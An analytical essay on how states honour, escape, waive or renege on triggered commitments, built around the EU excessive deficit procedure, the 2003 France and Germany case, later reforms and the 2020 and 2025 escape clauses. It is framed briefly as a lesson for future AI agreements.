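# Escape Clauses and Broken Promises: What States Do When Agreed Triggers Fire, and What This Means for AI Agreements

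## What a triggered commitment is and the ways out of one

A triggered commitment is a promise to act if a stated event happens. For example, European Union members have agreed that a government whose deficit rises above 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) must go through a series of corrective steps. If one member's deficit reaches 3.8%, finance ministers from the other countries have to act against a colleague, probably in a bad year, when higher taxes or lower spending will hurt most. They may do so, or they may find a reason not to.

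Governments have made promises of this kind about attacks on allies, breaches of nuclear deals and their own spending. AI companies have also made them, as if-then commitments to apply stated safeguards or halt if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on the most advanced AI exists, so the older government cases are the closest thing to evidence of how states would act under one.

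### The parts of the promise

The trigger in the deficit rule consists of an indicator and a threshold. Article 126 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) names the indicator, which is the ratio of a government's planned or actual deficit to GDP. The threshold is 3%, and the European Commission's *Excessive deficit procedure* page lists it with a separate limit of 60% of GDP for government debt. However, Article 126 excuses a deficit above 3% if the excess is "only exceptional and temporary" and the ratio stays near the limit.

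An official body then has to declare that the line has been crossed. The European Commission, the Union's executive, writes a report that also weighs government investment and the state of the economy. A committee of officials gives its opinion on the report, and the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, decides "after an overall assessment" whether an excessive deficit exists. Only the other member states vote, and any of them could be in the same position a year later.

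Under the excessive deficit procedure, if the Council finds that a government's deficit is excessive, it must recommend a correction within a set period, and the government is obliged to make it in that time. If the government ignores the recommendation, the Council "may decide" to give it formal notice, and if it ignores the notice, the Council "may decide" to impose penalties. These range from an order to publish extra information before selling bonds, through a deposit that earns no interest, to a fine. Both steps need a recommendation from the Commission and a qualified majority of the other members, and if nobody decides anything, they do not happen. For the stages before penalties, the treaty also bars the Commission and other members from bringing the ordinary lawsuits against a government for breaking EU law.

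American banking law has the opposite default to a "may decide" stage in Brussels, where a minister can lawfully do nothing. Buol and Vaughan (2003) explain in *Rules vs. Discretion* that supervisors had almost complete freedom over when to close a failing bank until a 1991 statute. Under that statute, supervisors keep their discretion while a bank's capital is above certain thresholds but must take specified steps once it falls below them, so failing to act at that point is illegal.

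### Five outcomes

From a deficit of 3.8%, events can go five ways:

1. Honoured: the Council sets a deadline and the government gets its deficit below 3% in time.
2. Escaped under a clause: a flood has pushed up spending for one year, and the ministers accept that the excess is exceptional, temporary and close to the limit.
3. Waived or rewritten: the ministers decide against the next step although it has fallen due, much as they did for France and Germany in 2003, or the members agree to raise the limit to 4%.
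4. Withdrawn from: the government gives notice and leaves the Union, and the deficit rule lapses for it along with everything else.
5. Reneged on: the Council orders cuts by a certain date, no clause excuses the government, and the deficit is still 3.8% when the date passes.

An escape clause in the full sense lifts an obligation that already applies. The flood example fits only loosely, because its exception is part of the trigger itself. Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* defines escape as a unilateral act by which a party temporarily suspends some or all of its obligations without leaving the treaty or violating it. The GATT, the postwar agreement on tariffs, had an escape clause for industries that imports had badly hurt, and members used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

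The Council can lawfully rewrite the commitment under Article 126, which lets it replace the protocol that contains the 3% figure if every member agrees and it has first consulted the European Parliament and the European Central Bank. A waiver requires much less, since at the "may decide" stages a failed vote or the absence of a vote can be enough.

In practice the categories overlap. A government can read an ambiguous term in its own favour and say that it has complied. Helfer lists both such self-interpretation and plain non-compliance as informal sources of flexibility. Some scholars defend non-compliance as a safety valve for treaties that would otherwise collapse.

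### Why it matters how a state gets out

The last four outcomes are hard to tell apart from the budget alone, because the government goes on borrowing in each case. Learning that the borrowing was legal does not reassure a neighbour that was worried about it. Similarly, a missile that a treaty used to forbid has the same range whether its owner left the treaty properly or cheated.

Escape clauses and withdrawal leave the other parties in different positions. A state that uses an escape clause remains a member, and its partners can expect the obligation to return. A state that withdraws usually has to give notice, most often six or twelve months. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) points out that all the state's obligations continue through that period, and that it remains answerable after leaving for earlier violations. The notice period also gives its partners time to bargain or prepare.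 If the state ignores the conditions for leaving, its exit has no legal effect, so it remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing.

Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that a state that leaves a treaty by its rules and a state that breaks those rules differ in their prospects of sanctions, the effect on their reputations and the responses of their partners. Cheating in international affairs is often easy to hide, so a government that announces its departure and opens itself to criticism shows the rules some respect, even as it rejects the treaty.

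Partners still resent withdrawal. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* studied what happened after a state left a multilateral treaty while the others stayed bound by it. There were 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010. Because one departure makes others more likely, Schmidt used only the 222 initial ones, and compared how often the remaining members and outside states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. Outside states showed no similar drop, though one would be expected if withdrawal hurt a state's general reputation, since they can see the withdrawal too. Schmidt argues that leaving damages particular relationships. When the treaty concerned security or economics, the damage also spread to agreements on other subjects.

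That is a real penalty for conduct that is normally lawful. But Schmidt did not compare states that left agreements with states that broke them, so the figure doesn't show how much a state gains by choosing the lawful way out.

### Cheap before, costly after

A finance minister with a deficit of 1% of GDP gives up almost nothing by promising to make cuts if it reaches 3%. Once the deficit is 3.8%, keeping the promise will anger voters, and the government has already received most of the benefits of making it, such as other governments' trust or cheaper loans. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

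*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account, using houses on a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if people believed it would never pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees.

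The mathematics fits into two periods. A policymaker chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the public makes decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and everyone agrees on a measure of social success, $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. The public's decisions follow the functions $X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$, so what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ takes $x_1$ as given and settles where

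$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

The best plan made in advance satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

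The added term is the effect of expected policy on earlier behaviour. In the flood plain example, it is the houses people do not build because they expect no levees. In the deficit rule, it would be the borrowing a government avoids because it expects the other ministers to act. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so the policymaker has no reason to count it. The two conditions agree only if expectations of later policy have no effect on early behaviour, or if that behaviour has no effect on the outcome.

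Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who shares the public's goals and takes the whole future into account, and even this policymaker does not keep to the better plan. Replacing bad ministers with good ones would therefore not fix the same problem in treaties.

It also means that much of a trigger's effect comes before it fires. Buol and Vaughan imagine supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5% of its assets, but remain free to change their minds. When a bank reaches 4.9%, keeping it open avoids the cost of winding it up. Bankers who expect supervisors to relent let their capital run down, and more banks end up near the threshold. A closure rule that supervisors could not bend would keep capital higher across the system.

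### Why the parties want exits anyway

A rule that nobody can bend removes the danger of bending it, but can do harm when something unforeseen happens. Buol and Vaughan describe a river that seldom floods and one year sweeps away the homes on its banks. The owners took no foolish risk, but a rule of "no bailout, period" leaves them with nothing. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), written for the award to Kydland and Prescott, mentions the same drawback and adds that later research on monetary policy mostly moved away from binding rules and concentrated on handing decisions to independent central banks with a stated objective. Applied to the deficit example, that reform would still leave room for judgement but would give the decision to someone else.

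Governments negotiating treaties have usually kept the right to judge for themselves and written exits into the text. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because governments that know they can leave if things turn out badly are more willing to join and to accept deeper obligations. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes a similar case for escape clauses. In its model, leaders know how much pressure they face from domestic industries today but cannot predict next year's. A clause that lets a government break the rules for one period and then return can preserve an agreement that a single bad year would otherwise end, so long as the government faces some penalty for using it.

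An easy exit helps mostly at signing and does harm later. If leaving is too easy, governments will leave whenever compliance becomes awkward, and their partners, expecting this, will invest less in complying themselves. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and others will stay in and cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome. Helfer says negotiators have to balance these risks and does not claim there is one right setting.

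States include withdrawal provisions in their agreements more often than escape clauses. In the sample analysed in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), 70% of agreements have a withdrawal provision and only 19% have an escape clause. Just 13 agreements, about 6%, have neither of these nor a fixed end date. Under most of the agreements in the sample, a government in a genuine emergency therefore has no clause that lets it pause its commitments, though it may well have one that lets it leave for good.

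### When the treaty is silent

If a treaty does not specify how a party may get out of it, the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply (FCDO, 1980). The Convention covers treaties between states, so it does not apply to a company's if-then commitment.

Article 54 allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Article 57 applies the same test to suspension, so a state that wants only a temporary pause generally needs either a treaty clause that allows it or the consent of all the other parties.

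Under Article 56, a party can withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. According to Helfer, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only with the consent of every other party. Denmark refused, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant.

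The "nature of the treaty" test is vague because the drafters could not agree on a clearer one. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the rules for a UN commission of lawyers, proposed one list of treaties that a party could leave and another of treaties that would run indefinitely. Treaties of alliance and technical cooperation were among those on the first list, and disarmament treaties were among those on the second. The final article contains neither list. An AI treaty without an exit clause could plausibly have gone on either.

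Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any of them may suspend its own performance. This last rule seems to cover an agreement in which each party holds back only because the others do.

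Article 62 lets a party leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use it if its own breach caused the change. A state that invokes Article 60 or 62 must notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Article 62 is a poor way out of a triggered commitment because the parties named the triggering event in advance and can hardly claim that they did not foresee it.

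## The 2003 suspension of the deficit procedure against France and Germany

In 2003, France and Germany both had deficits above 3% of GDP, and the excessive deficit procedure was getting close to penalties. Their finance ministers also appealed to changed circumstances, saying that a sudden slump had made the Council's demands out of date. The Council had already declared both deficits excessive, so nobody disputed that the trigger had been met. The dispute was over whether the Council had to take the next step.

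### Eight steps and five votes

In 2003 the procedure was in Article 104 of the EC Treaty, the forerunner of Article 126. The Stability and Growth Pact, a resolution and two regulations from 1997, added deadlines. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) traces the Pact mainly to a German initiative. The table shows how far the procedure went against each country.

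| Step under Article 104 | Council vote? | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission reports on the deficit | No | 19 November 2002 | 2 April 2003 |
| Committee of officials gives an opinion | No | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Commission sends the Council its opinion and a recommendation | No | January 2003 | May 2003 |
| Council decides that an excessive deficit exists (paragraph 6) | Yes | 21 January 2003 | 3 June 2003 |
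| Council recommends a correction (paragraph 7) | Yes | 21 January 2003 | 3 June 2003 |
| Council finds that the government has taken no effective action (paragraph 8) | Yes | Vote failed, 25 November 2003 | Vote failed, 25 November 2003 |
| Council gives formal notice (paragraph 9) | Yes, euro-area states only | Vote failed, 25 November 2003; passed 14 March 2006 | Vote failed, 25 November 2003 |
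| Council demands a deposit, which can become a fine (paragraph 11) | Yes, euro-area states only | Never reached | Never reached |

The Commission could open a case on its own but needed the ministers' approval to take it further. From paragraph 7 onwards, every measure required two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned, although that country could take part in the earlier vote on whether its deficit was excessive. The 1997 regulation gave a government at most four months to act on a recommendation. If the Council then found that it had not acted, formal notice was due within a month, and sanctions within two months of the notice. The standard sanction was the interest-free deposit, which the Council would turn into a fine if the deficit was still excessive two years later.

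Germany's deficit was 3.7% of GDP in 2002, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 5 June 2007* (2007), which eventually closed the case. The Council told Germany to bring the deficit below 3% by 2004 and to take measures by 21 May 2003. Germany adopted measures worth about 1% of GDP, the Commission judged them adequate, and the procedure was put on hold, as the regulation allows while a government is complying. The economy then stalled. The European Commission's *Europese Commissie zet excessieve begrotingstekort-procedure tegen Duitsland voort*, a press release from 18 November 2003, put the 2003 deficit at more than 4% and called Germany's action inadequate.

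France's deficit was initially reported as 3.1% of GDP for 2002 and rose to 4.2% in 2003, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 January 2007* (2007) records. France too had to bring its deficit below 3% by 2004, and it had until 3 October 2003 to take measures. Five days after that deadline, the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action. In early November the euro-area ministers postponed their decision until 25 November, with only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objecting, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). As a result, the French and German cases came up at the same meeting.

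For each country the Commission wanted a finding of no effective action, followed by formal notice. The notices would have given both governments an extra year, until 2005, to get below 3%. In return they would have had to reduce their cyclically adjusted deficits in 2004, by 1% of GDP in France and 0.8% in Germany. (The cyclically adjusted deficit is an estimate of what the deficit would be without the effects of a boom or slump.)

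### Counting the votes

CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council* lists the voting weights in force from 1995 until May 2004. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, and Spain had eight. Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal had five each, Austria and Sweden four each, Denmark, Finland and Ireland three each, and Luxembourg two. The total was 87 votes.

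Only euro-area states could vote on formal notice, which excluded the 17 votes of the United Kingdom, Sweden and Denmark. The country concerned could not vote either, which removed another ten and left 60. Approval required two-thirds of these, or 40 votes, so any group with 21 could block. Germany and Italy had 20 votes between them when the ministers voted on France, so they needed only one more ally, and even Luxembourg would have been enough. When the ministers voted on Germany, France could take Germany's place in the coalition.

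The official account of the meeting, the Council of the European Union's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), names the states that voted in favour each time. Adding up their weights gives the same result for both countries:

| Proposal | Votes available | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of no effective action | 77 | 52 | 37 |
| Formal notice | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Ministers' substitute text | 60 | 40 | 40 |

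Belgium, Greece, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland voted for formal notice in both cases. Denmark and Sweden joined them in voting for the finding of no effective action, on which all members except the accused could vote. The United Kingdom did not support that finding, as Gordon Brown, then finance minister, told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). Abstaining had the same effect as voting no, because the threshold was a share of all available votes.

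Germany's ten votes would have been exactly enough to carry the notice against France, and France's ten would have done the same against Germany. But barring each country from voting on the other would not have changed the result if everyone else had voted the same way. Each notice would have had 30 votes out of 50, with 34 needed, so Italy, Portugal, Ireland and Luxembourg could have blocked it on their own.

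Some of those allies had their own budgets to consider. A leaked American diplomatic cable, published by Scoop as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, attributed Italy's position to self-interest, because Italy expected its deficit to be close to 3% the following year. The cable also reported that German officials privately thought France had been disdainful of the rules, while the Commission assumed Germany would back France anyway. France insisted on equal treatment with Germany and let Germany do most of the talking.

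### What the ministers adopted instead

After the votes failed, the ministers adopted a set of "conclusions" for each country. These also needed 40 votes and got exactly 40. Belgium and Greece, which had just voted for formal notice, supported them, and if either had withheld its votes, the conclusions would not have passed.

In the conclusions, the Council agreed to hold the procedures "in abeyance for the time being" and gave both countries until 2005 to get their deficits below 3% of GDP. It asked France to cut its cyclically adjusted deficit by 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.6%, each 0.2 points less than the Commission wanted. The Council said it was ready to consider formal notice again if either country failed to keep its commitments.

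The ministers had a good economic defence. In the spring the Commission had expected the French economy to grow by 1.1% in 2003 and 2.3% in 2004, but by the autumn it had cut those forecasts to 0.1% and 1.7%. It estimated that Germany had lost about two percentage points of growth over the two years since its forecast of autumn 2002. Both governments also argued, as Deutsche Welle reported, that more spending cuts or tax rises would make a bad economy worse. Germany could add that it had taken the measures the Council asked for and that the Commission had approved them in May.

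The Commission agreed with much of this. It had proposed the extra year itself, and when it later sued the Council it did not contest the economic case for changing the deadlines, according to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004). It objected instead to how the Council had acted, rejecting its recommendations without the adequate explanation the Pact required and then making up its own procedure. "We cannot have rules à la carte," the Commission said the next day, in a statement quoted by Davies (2003).

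The small size of the gap weakens the ministers' defence. An extra cut of 0.2% of GDP is very unlikely to have seriously harmed either economy, and it does not explain why Germany would not accept formal notice in any form. According to the cable, Germany even rejected a draft assuring it that notice would not lead automatically to sanctions if it was doing its best to reduce the deficit. Dutzler and Hable likewise conclude that the ministers balked mainly at taking the last step before sanctions, and that the size of the cuts mattered less.

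Still, the Commission had a weaker case against Germany than against France. The treaty provides for notice when a government "persists" in failing to follow recommendations, but the Commission was relying on a forecast that Germany would miss a deadline more than a year away. The cable's writers doubted that this would convince a judge. A German official told them that the Commission had known since early November that it lacked the votes, and could have proposed revised recommendations instead.

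### The judgment in Case C-27/04

The Commission sued in January 2004, asking the Court of Justice to annul both the Council's failure to adopt the recommended decisions and the conclusions the Council adopted instead. The Court ruled on 13 July.

The Court would not consider the failed votes because they had produced no decision to annul. A decision under paragraph 8 or 9 exists only if the required majority votes for it, and no EU rule creates an implied decision after a certain time. The deadlines in the 1997 regulation did not change this, because they were meant to speed the Council up and it could still act after they had passed.

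The Council called its conclusions a political text with no legal force, but the Court found that they changed the legal position in two ways. They made the suspension depend on new promises from France and Germany, so ministers would judge each country by those promises instead of its existing recommendations. They also moved the deadline for correcting the deficits to 2005. Under the regulation, the Council could suspend a procedure only if the government was complying. It could change a recommendation only if the Commission first proposed the change, and the Commission had not.

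The Council had also wrongly adopted the conclusions under the rules for formal notice, with only euro-area states voting. All members except the state concerned were entitled to vote on a revised recommendation, which would have needed 52 of 77 votes. The conclusions had 40, and even with Britain's ten they would have fallen two short. The Court annulled the parts suspending the procedures and changing the recommendations.

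The Court accepted that a procedure can stop "de facto" when ministers fail to reach a majority, so the Council could have put the cases on hold without adopting any text. It broke the law by putting the pause in writing and attaching conditions. The Council had argued that silence would have damaged the Pact's credibility and left currency markets in uncertainty, which may well be true.

The Court pointed out that the Commission could bring a different kind of case, an action for failure to act, but declined to decide whether the Council could ever have a duty to give notice. The treaty provides that the Council "may decide" to give notice, while the regulation requires that any such decision "shall be taken" within a month. Dutzler and Hable think the prospects of such a case were uncertain, but they find it hard to understand why the Commission did not bring one as an alternative.

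### The ministers get their deadline

The judgment put the original recommendations back in force with their 2004 deadline, but by July 2004 there was little chance of meeting it. The Commission decided to wait until the autumn before recommending anything, as *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004) reported that week. In December it concluded that 2005 should count as the deadline for both countries, and in January 2005 the Council agreed. This had been the main demand of the ministers' unlawful conclusions, and it became official policy because those conclusions had used up so much time. The European Commission (2007) later justified the new deadline by the "unique circumstances" that the conclusions and the ruling had created.

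France brought its deficit down to 3.7% of GDP in 2004 and 2.9% in 2005, just in time. In its decision closing the case, the Council credited better control of spending, but also substantial one-off revenues and higher-than-expected tax receipts. Excluding one-off measures, France's underlying budget balance improved by 0.4% of GDP in 2004, half of what the Council had asked for in its conclusions for that year.

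Germany missed the new deadline as well. Its 2005 deficit was 3.3% of GDP, above the limit for the fourth year in a row. In March 2006 the Council gave Germany formal notice, a step it had refused to take in 2003, and set a deadline of 2007. Germany met that deadline a year early, with a deficit of 1.7% in 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Commission recommends abrogation of excessive deficit procedures against Germany, Greece and Malta*. The Council closed the French case in January 2007 and the German one that June.

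### Rewriting the Pact

In June 2005 the members amended the 1997 regulation. Regulation 1056/2005 gave governments six months instead of four to act on a recommendation, and extended the whole procedure from ten months to sixteen. It also loosened the definition of an exceptional deficit, so that any year of negative growth, or a long period of very low growth, could count. If a government had taken effective action and an unexpected economic shock then hit its finances, the Council could now give it a revised recommendation with a later deadline, if the Commission recommended this. Germany had wanted almost exactly that in November 2003. The amendment lawfully made the improvised waiver a regular part of the procedure.

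The next big change tightened enforcement. During the euro-area debt crisis, the EU adopted Regulation 1173/2011, which reversed the voting rule for some sanctions on euro-area states. If the Council finds that a government has taken no effective action on its deficit, the Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro-area ministers votes it down within ten days. The wider package also created the general escape clause that the EU used in 2020.

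In 2003, the states that did not support formal notice had 30 of the 60 votes. That was more than enough to block a proposal that needed 40 votes to pass, but it would not have been enough under a reversed rule that required 40 votes to reject the proposal. The reversed rule does not apply to the finding of no effective action, which still needs an ordinary majority. However, in a separate treaty signed in 2012, the euro-area governments promised to support the Commission at that stage unless a qualified majority of them was opposed.

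Spain and Portugal tested the new system in 2016. Spain's deficit had been about 5% of GDP in 2015 and Portugal's more than 4%. On 12 July the Council found that neither had taken effective action, a finding it had refused to make against France and Germany. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, but the 2011 regulation allowed it to reduce or cancel it because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the government's reasoned request. The Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, and the Council agreed in August. Both countries also got new deadlines.

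The 2011 reform had made it hard for ministers to protect each other from a fine that the Commission wanted, but it could do little when the Commission did not want a fine either. The reform had largely moved the power to waive the penalty from the Council to the Commission, which used it at the first opportunity.

Between the launch of the euro in 1999 and the end of 2024, the Council did not fine any government for an excessive deficit. It did fine Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, but for misreported regional figures.

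### Did 2003 destroy the Pact's credibility?

Many people criticised the suspension at the time. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned of "serious dangers", and the Bank had already thought the Commission's milder proposals stretched the rules to the limit. Austria's chancellor called the decision "a sin" in remarks carried by the Mail & Guardian, and complained that large countries were getting special treatment. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, said he was outraged that Germany would disregard a pact it had helped to create.

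Financial markets barely reacted to the suspension. Some find this reassuring, but it could equally mean that investors had never expected fines. The *Financial Times* reported that many economists had always regarded the Pact as a paper tiger. If they were right, the Pact had little credibility left for the suspension to damage.

The two governments' later conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. Both took longer than the Council had originally allowed, but both got their deficits below 3%, and Germany accepted formal notice in 2006 when the Commission asked for it again. The notice itself deserves little credit for the German recovery. The Council of the European Union's *Raad van Ministers maant Duitsland om excessief begrotingstekort aan te pakken* (2006) shows that on 22 February 2006, three weeks before the notice, the government had adopted a draft budget and a plan to raise value-added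 tax from 16% to 19%. The government may have been trying to pre-empt a notice it expected, or it may equally have wanted to fix its budget for its own reasons.

French and German ministers kept aiming for the 3% limit and accepted deadlines for reaching it even while they refused the procedure's next step, so the claim is too strong if it means that governments stopped caring about the limit. The suspension did weaken the threat of a fine, which had been untested before 2003. Afterwards, every finance minister knew that a country with a few allies could stop the procedure before it reached that point. The 2011 reform was meant to restore the threat, but the fines of zero for Spain and Portugal in 2016 suggest that it didn't succeed. Portugal's treatment also counts against the idea that only the largest members could expect leniency.

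## The EU's escape clauses of 2020 and 2025

In 2003, finance ministers put the French and German cases on hold on terms they had to invent themselves, and the Court of Justice annulled the pause. The 2011 reform gave them a lawful pause that could cover every government at once. They first used it in March 2020, and it lasted almost four years.

The Council of the European Union's *EGR* (2023), a working paper for national officials, gives the wording of this general escape clause. In a "severe economic downturn for the euro area or the Union as a whole", governments may temporarily depart from the path towards sounder budgets that they have agreed with the EU, "provided that this does not endanger fiscal sustainability in the medium term". The wording sets no end date and no limit on the extra borrowing. The same articles contain a narrower clause for an unusual event that hits one country's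 finances. Several governments had already used the narrower clause, for example after exceptional arrivals of refugees or heightened terrorist threats.

The Commission announced on 20 March 2020 that the conditions for the general clause were met and asked the Council to endorse this. The finance ministers agreed three days later.

### What the clause switched off

The clause lifted the requirement for governments to improve their budgets by a certain amount each year. The Commission pointed out at the time that it did not suspend the deficit procedure, and the 3% and 60% limits stayed in the treaty. Governments kept sending their budget plans to Brussels. Romania, whose deficit had been too high before the pandemic, stayed in the deficit procedure that the Council opened against it in April 2020.

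For every other member, the deficit procedure stopped in practice. Nearly every member's deficit went above 3% of GDP in 2020. In May the Commission wrote reports on every member except Romania, the first step in a deficit case, but proposed no further steps. The Council did not open another deficit procedure until July 2024. The European Fiscal Board, an independent panel that advises the Commission, described the result as a de facto freeze of the rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause*.

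The clause itself gave governments less protection than most people assumed. They were also protected by the Commission's restraint in opening new deficit procedures. A government reading only the regulation in 2020 could not have known that it would be safe from a new procedure for four years.

### Did it outlast the downturn?

The clause had no end date, so someone had to decide when to end it. In March 2021 the European Commission proposed a test, described in *Commission presents updated approach to fiscal policy response to coronavirus pandemic* (2021). The main criterion would be whether output in the EU or the euro area had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Under the forecasts at the time, the clause would stay in force through 2022 and end in 2023. The Commission confirmed that plan in June 2021, when it expected EU output to return to its end-of-2019 level in the last quarter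 of 2021.

The table sets each decision beside the EU's output at about that time. The output figures are rounded.

| Date | Decision | EU output compared with end-2019 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Ministers agree to activate the clause | About 14% lower by the second quarter |
| March 2021 | Commission proposes the output test and expects to keep the clause for 2022 | About 4% lower |
| Autumn 2021 | None | Back to the same level |
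| May 2022 | Commission keeps the clause for 2023 as well | 1% to 2% higher |
| March 2023 | Commission confirms that the clause will end that December | About 3% higher |
| December 2023 | Clause ends | About 3% higher |

The reason for activating the clause no longer applied by the autumn of 2021 under the Commission's own measure, but the clause stayed in force for more than two more years.

Keeping the clause active in 2022 is fairly easy to defend. Governments drafted their 2022 budgets in autumn 2021, when the recovery was still new. The test, which was whether output had returned to its end-2019 level, was also a low bar. Before the pandemic the Commission had expected the EU economy to grow by 1.4% a year, and at that rate output in autumn 2021 would have been about 2.5% above its end-2019 level. An economy that is only as large as it was two years earlier still has idle workers and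 lower tax receipts than expected. Paolo Gentiloni, then the economy commissioner, said that for 2022 it was "better to err towards doing too much rather than too little". He had in mind the euro crisis, when many economists thought governments had cut spending too early.

The extension to 2023 is harder to reconcile with the clause's wording. In May 2022, the Commission justified it by citing an uncertain outlook caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, very high energy prices and disrupted supply chains. However, that month it forecast growth of 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023, which would not have counted as a severe downturn even under the Pact's looser 2005 definition. The Commission was therefore extending the clause because a downturn might come. Growth was about 3.5% in 2022 and fell to around 0.5% in 2023, so the worry was reasonable even though no severe downturn followed.

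The Commission also had a narrower option. In March 2021 it had promised that if the general clause ended before some countries had recovered, it would make full use of the Pact's other flexibilities for them. It could have done the same for countries hit especially hard by the energy shock.

### Waiting for better rules

The members were also rewriting the rules, which probably mattered as much as the energy shock. Under the old Pact, a government with debt above 60% of GDP had to cut the excess by an average of one-twentieth a year. Italy's debt was about 140% of GDP, so the rule implied a reduction of $(140-60)/20 = 4$ percentage points every year. Few people in Brussels thought that was sensible after a pandemic. The European Commission said in its *Fiscal policy guidance for 2024* (2023) that it would not be appropriate to return to applying only the pre-2020 rules.

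That is a good argument for changing the debt rule, but it has nothing to do with a severe downturn. The Commission used the clause partly as a bridge between two sets of rules, but the clause ended in December 2023 and the new regulation did not enter into force until the following April. In between, the old rules applied, and the Commission worked as much of the planned reform into its advice as the law allowed.

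The European Fiscal Board had foreseen the problem in November 2021. It thought activating the clause had been right, but that the renewal and the planned end date left too much room for political manoeuvre. Governments, national watchdogs and investors could not tell when or how the rules would return. Some governments had used the emergency to make permanent spending or tax decisions without saying how they would pay for them. The Board wanted the EU to reserve the clause for truly exceptional circumstances, tie its start and end to an independent economic analysis, name the body in charge of it, and set out how the normal rules would return.

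The Commission at least kept its promises about ending the clause. It had said in March 2023 that it would open no deficit cases that spring and would propose some in spring 2024, using the final figures for 2023. It did so, and in July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. Gentiloni maintained that triggering the clause had been "the right thing to do", since it had let governments soften the effects of the pandemic and the war. The rules did come back, although the clause's long duration made them somewhat less predictable.

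### The 2024 clauses

Under the reformed rules, set out in Regulation 2024/1263, the Council now sets each country a maximum growth rate for its "net expenditure". This is roughly government spending minus interest payments, EU-funded programmes and the extra unemployment benefits paid in a slump, adjusted for changes in taxes. The ceilings cover four or five years, and a control account records how far a government goes over or under them.

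National officials disagreed about who should be able to suspend the ceilings. According to the Council of the European Union paper, some wanted to leave the decision mainly to the Commission, "as has been the case in practice so far". Others wanted more say for ministers or a role for independent institutions, and some asked for numerical indicators to determine when a clause starts and stops.

The final regulation gave the decision to the Council, acting on a recommendation from the Commission, and set no numerical trigger. The general clause in Article 25 still requires a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, but an activation now lasts one year. The Council can renew it for up to a year at a time while the downturn persists.

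A government must request the use of the national clause in Article 26. Exceptional circumstances outside its control must have a major impact on its public finances, and the deviation must not endanger medium-term fiscal sustainability. The Council must set a time limit, which it can extend by up to a year at a time if the circumstances continue.

The most important change is probably that a clause under the 2024 rules lapses unless the Commission recommends an extension and the Council agrees to it. In 2021 and 2022, the old clause would have stayed in force if nobody had decided anything.

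### One clause, many countries

The national clause got its first large test within a year, on a scale its drafters may not have had in mind. In March 2025 the Commission invited all 27 members to request it together so that they could spend more on defence. The exceptional circumstance was Russia's war against Ukraine.

On 8 July 2025 the Council activated the clause for 15 countries. According to Tidey's *15 EU countries allowed to violate deficit limit for defence spending*, each could spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP a year on defence for four years, even if this took its deficit above 3%. All other spending stayed under the normal rules.

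Germany had also applied but had to wait until October for the Council's approval. Its new government had not yet submitted the medium-term plan that the Council uses to set spending ceilings, so there was no ceiling to depart from.

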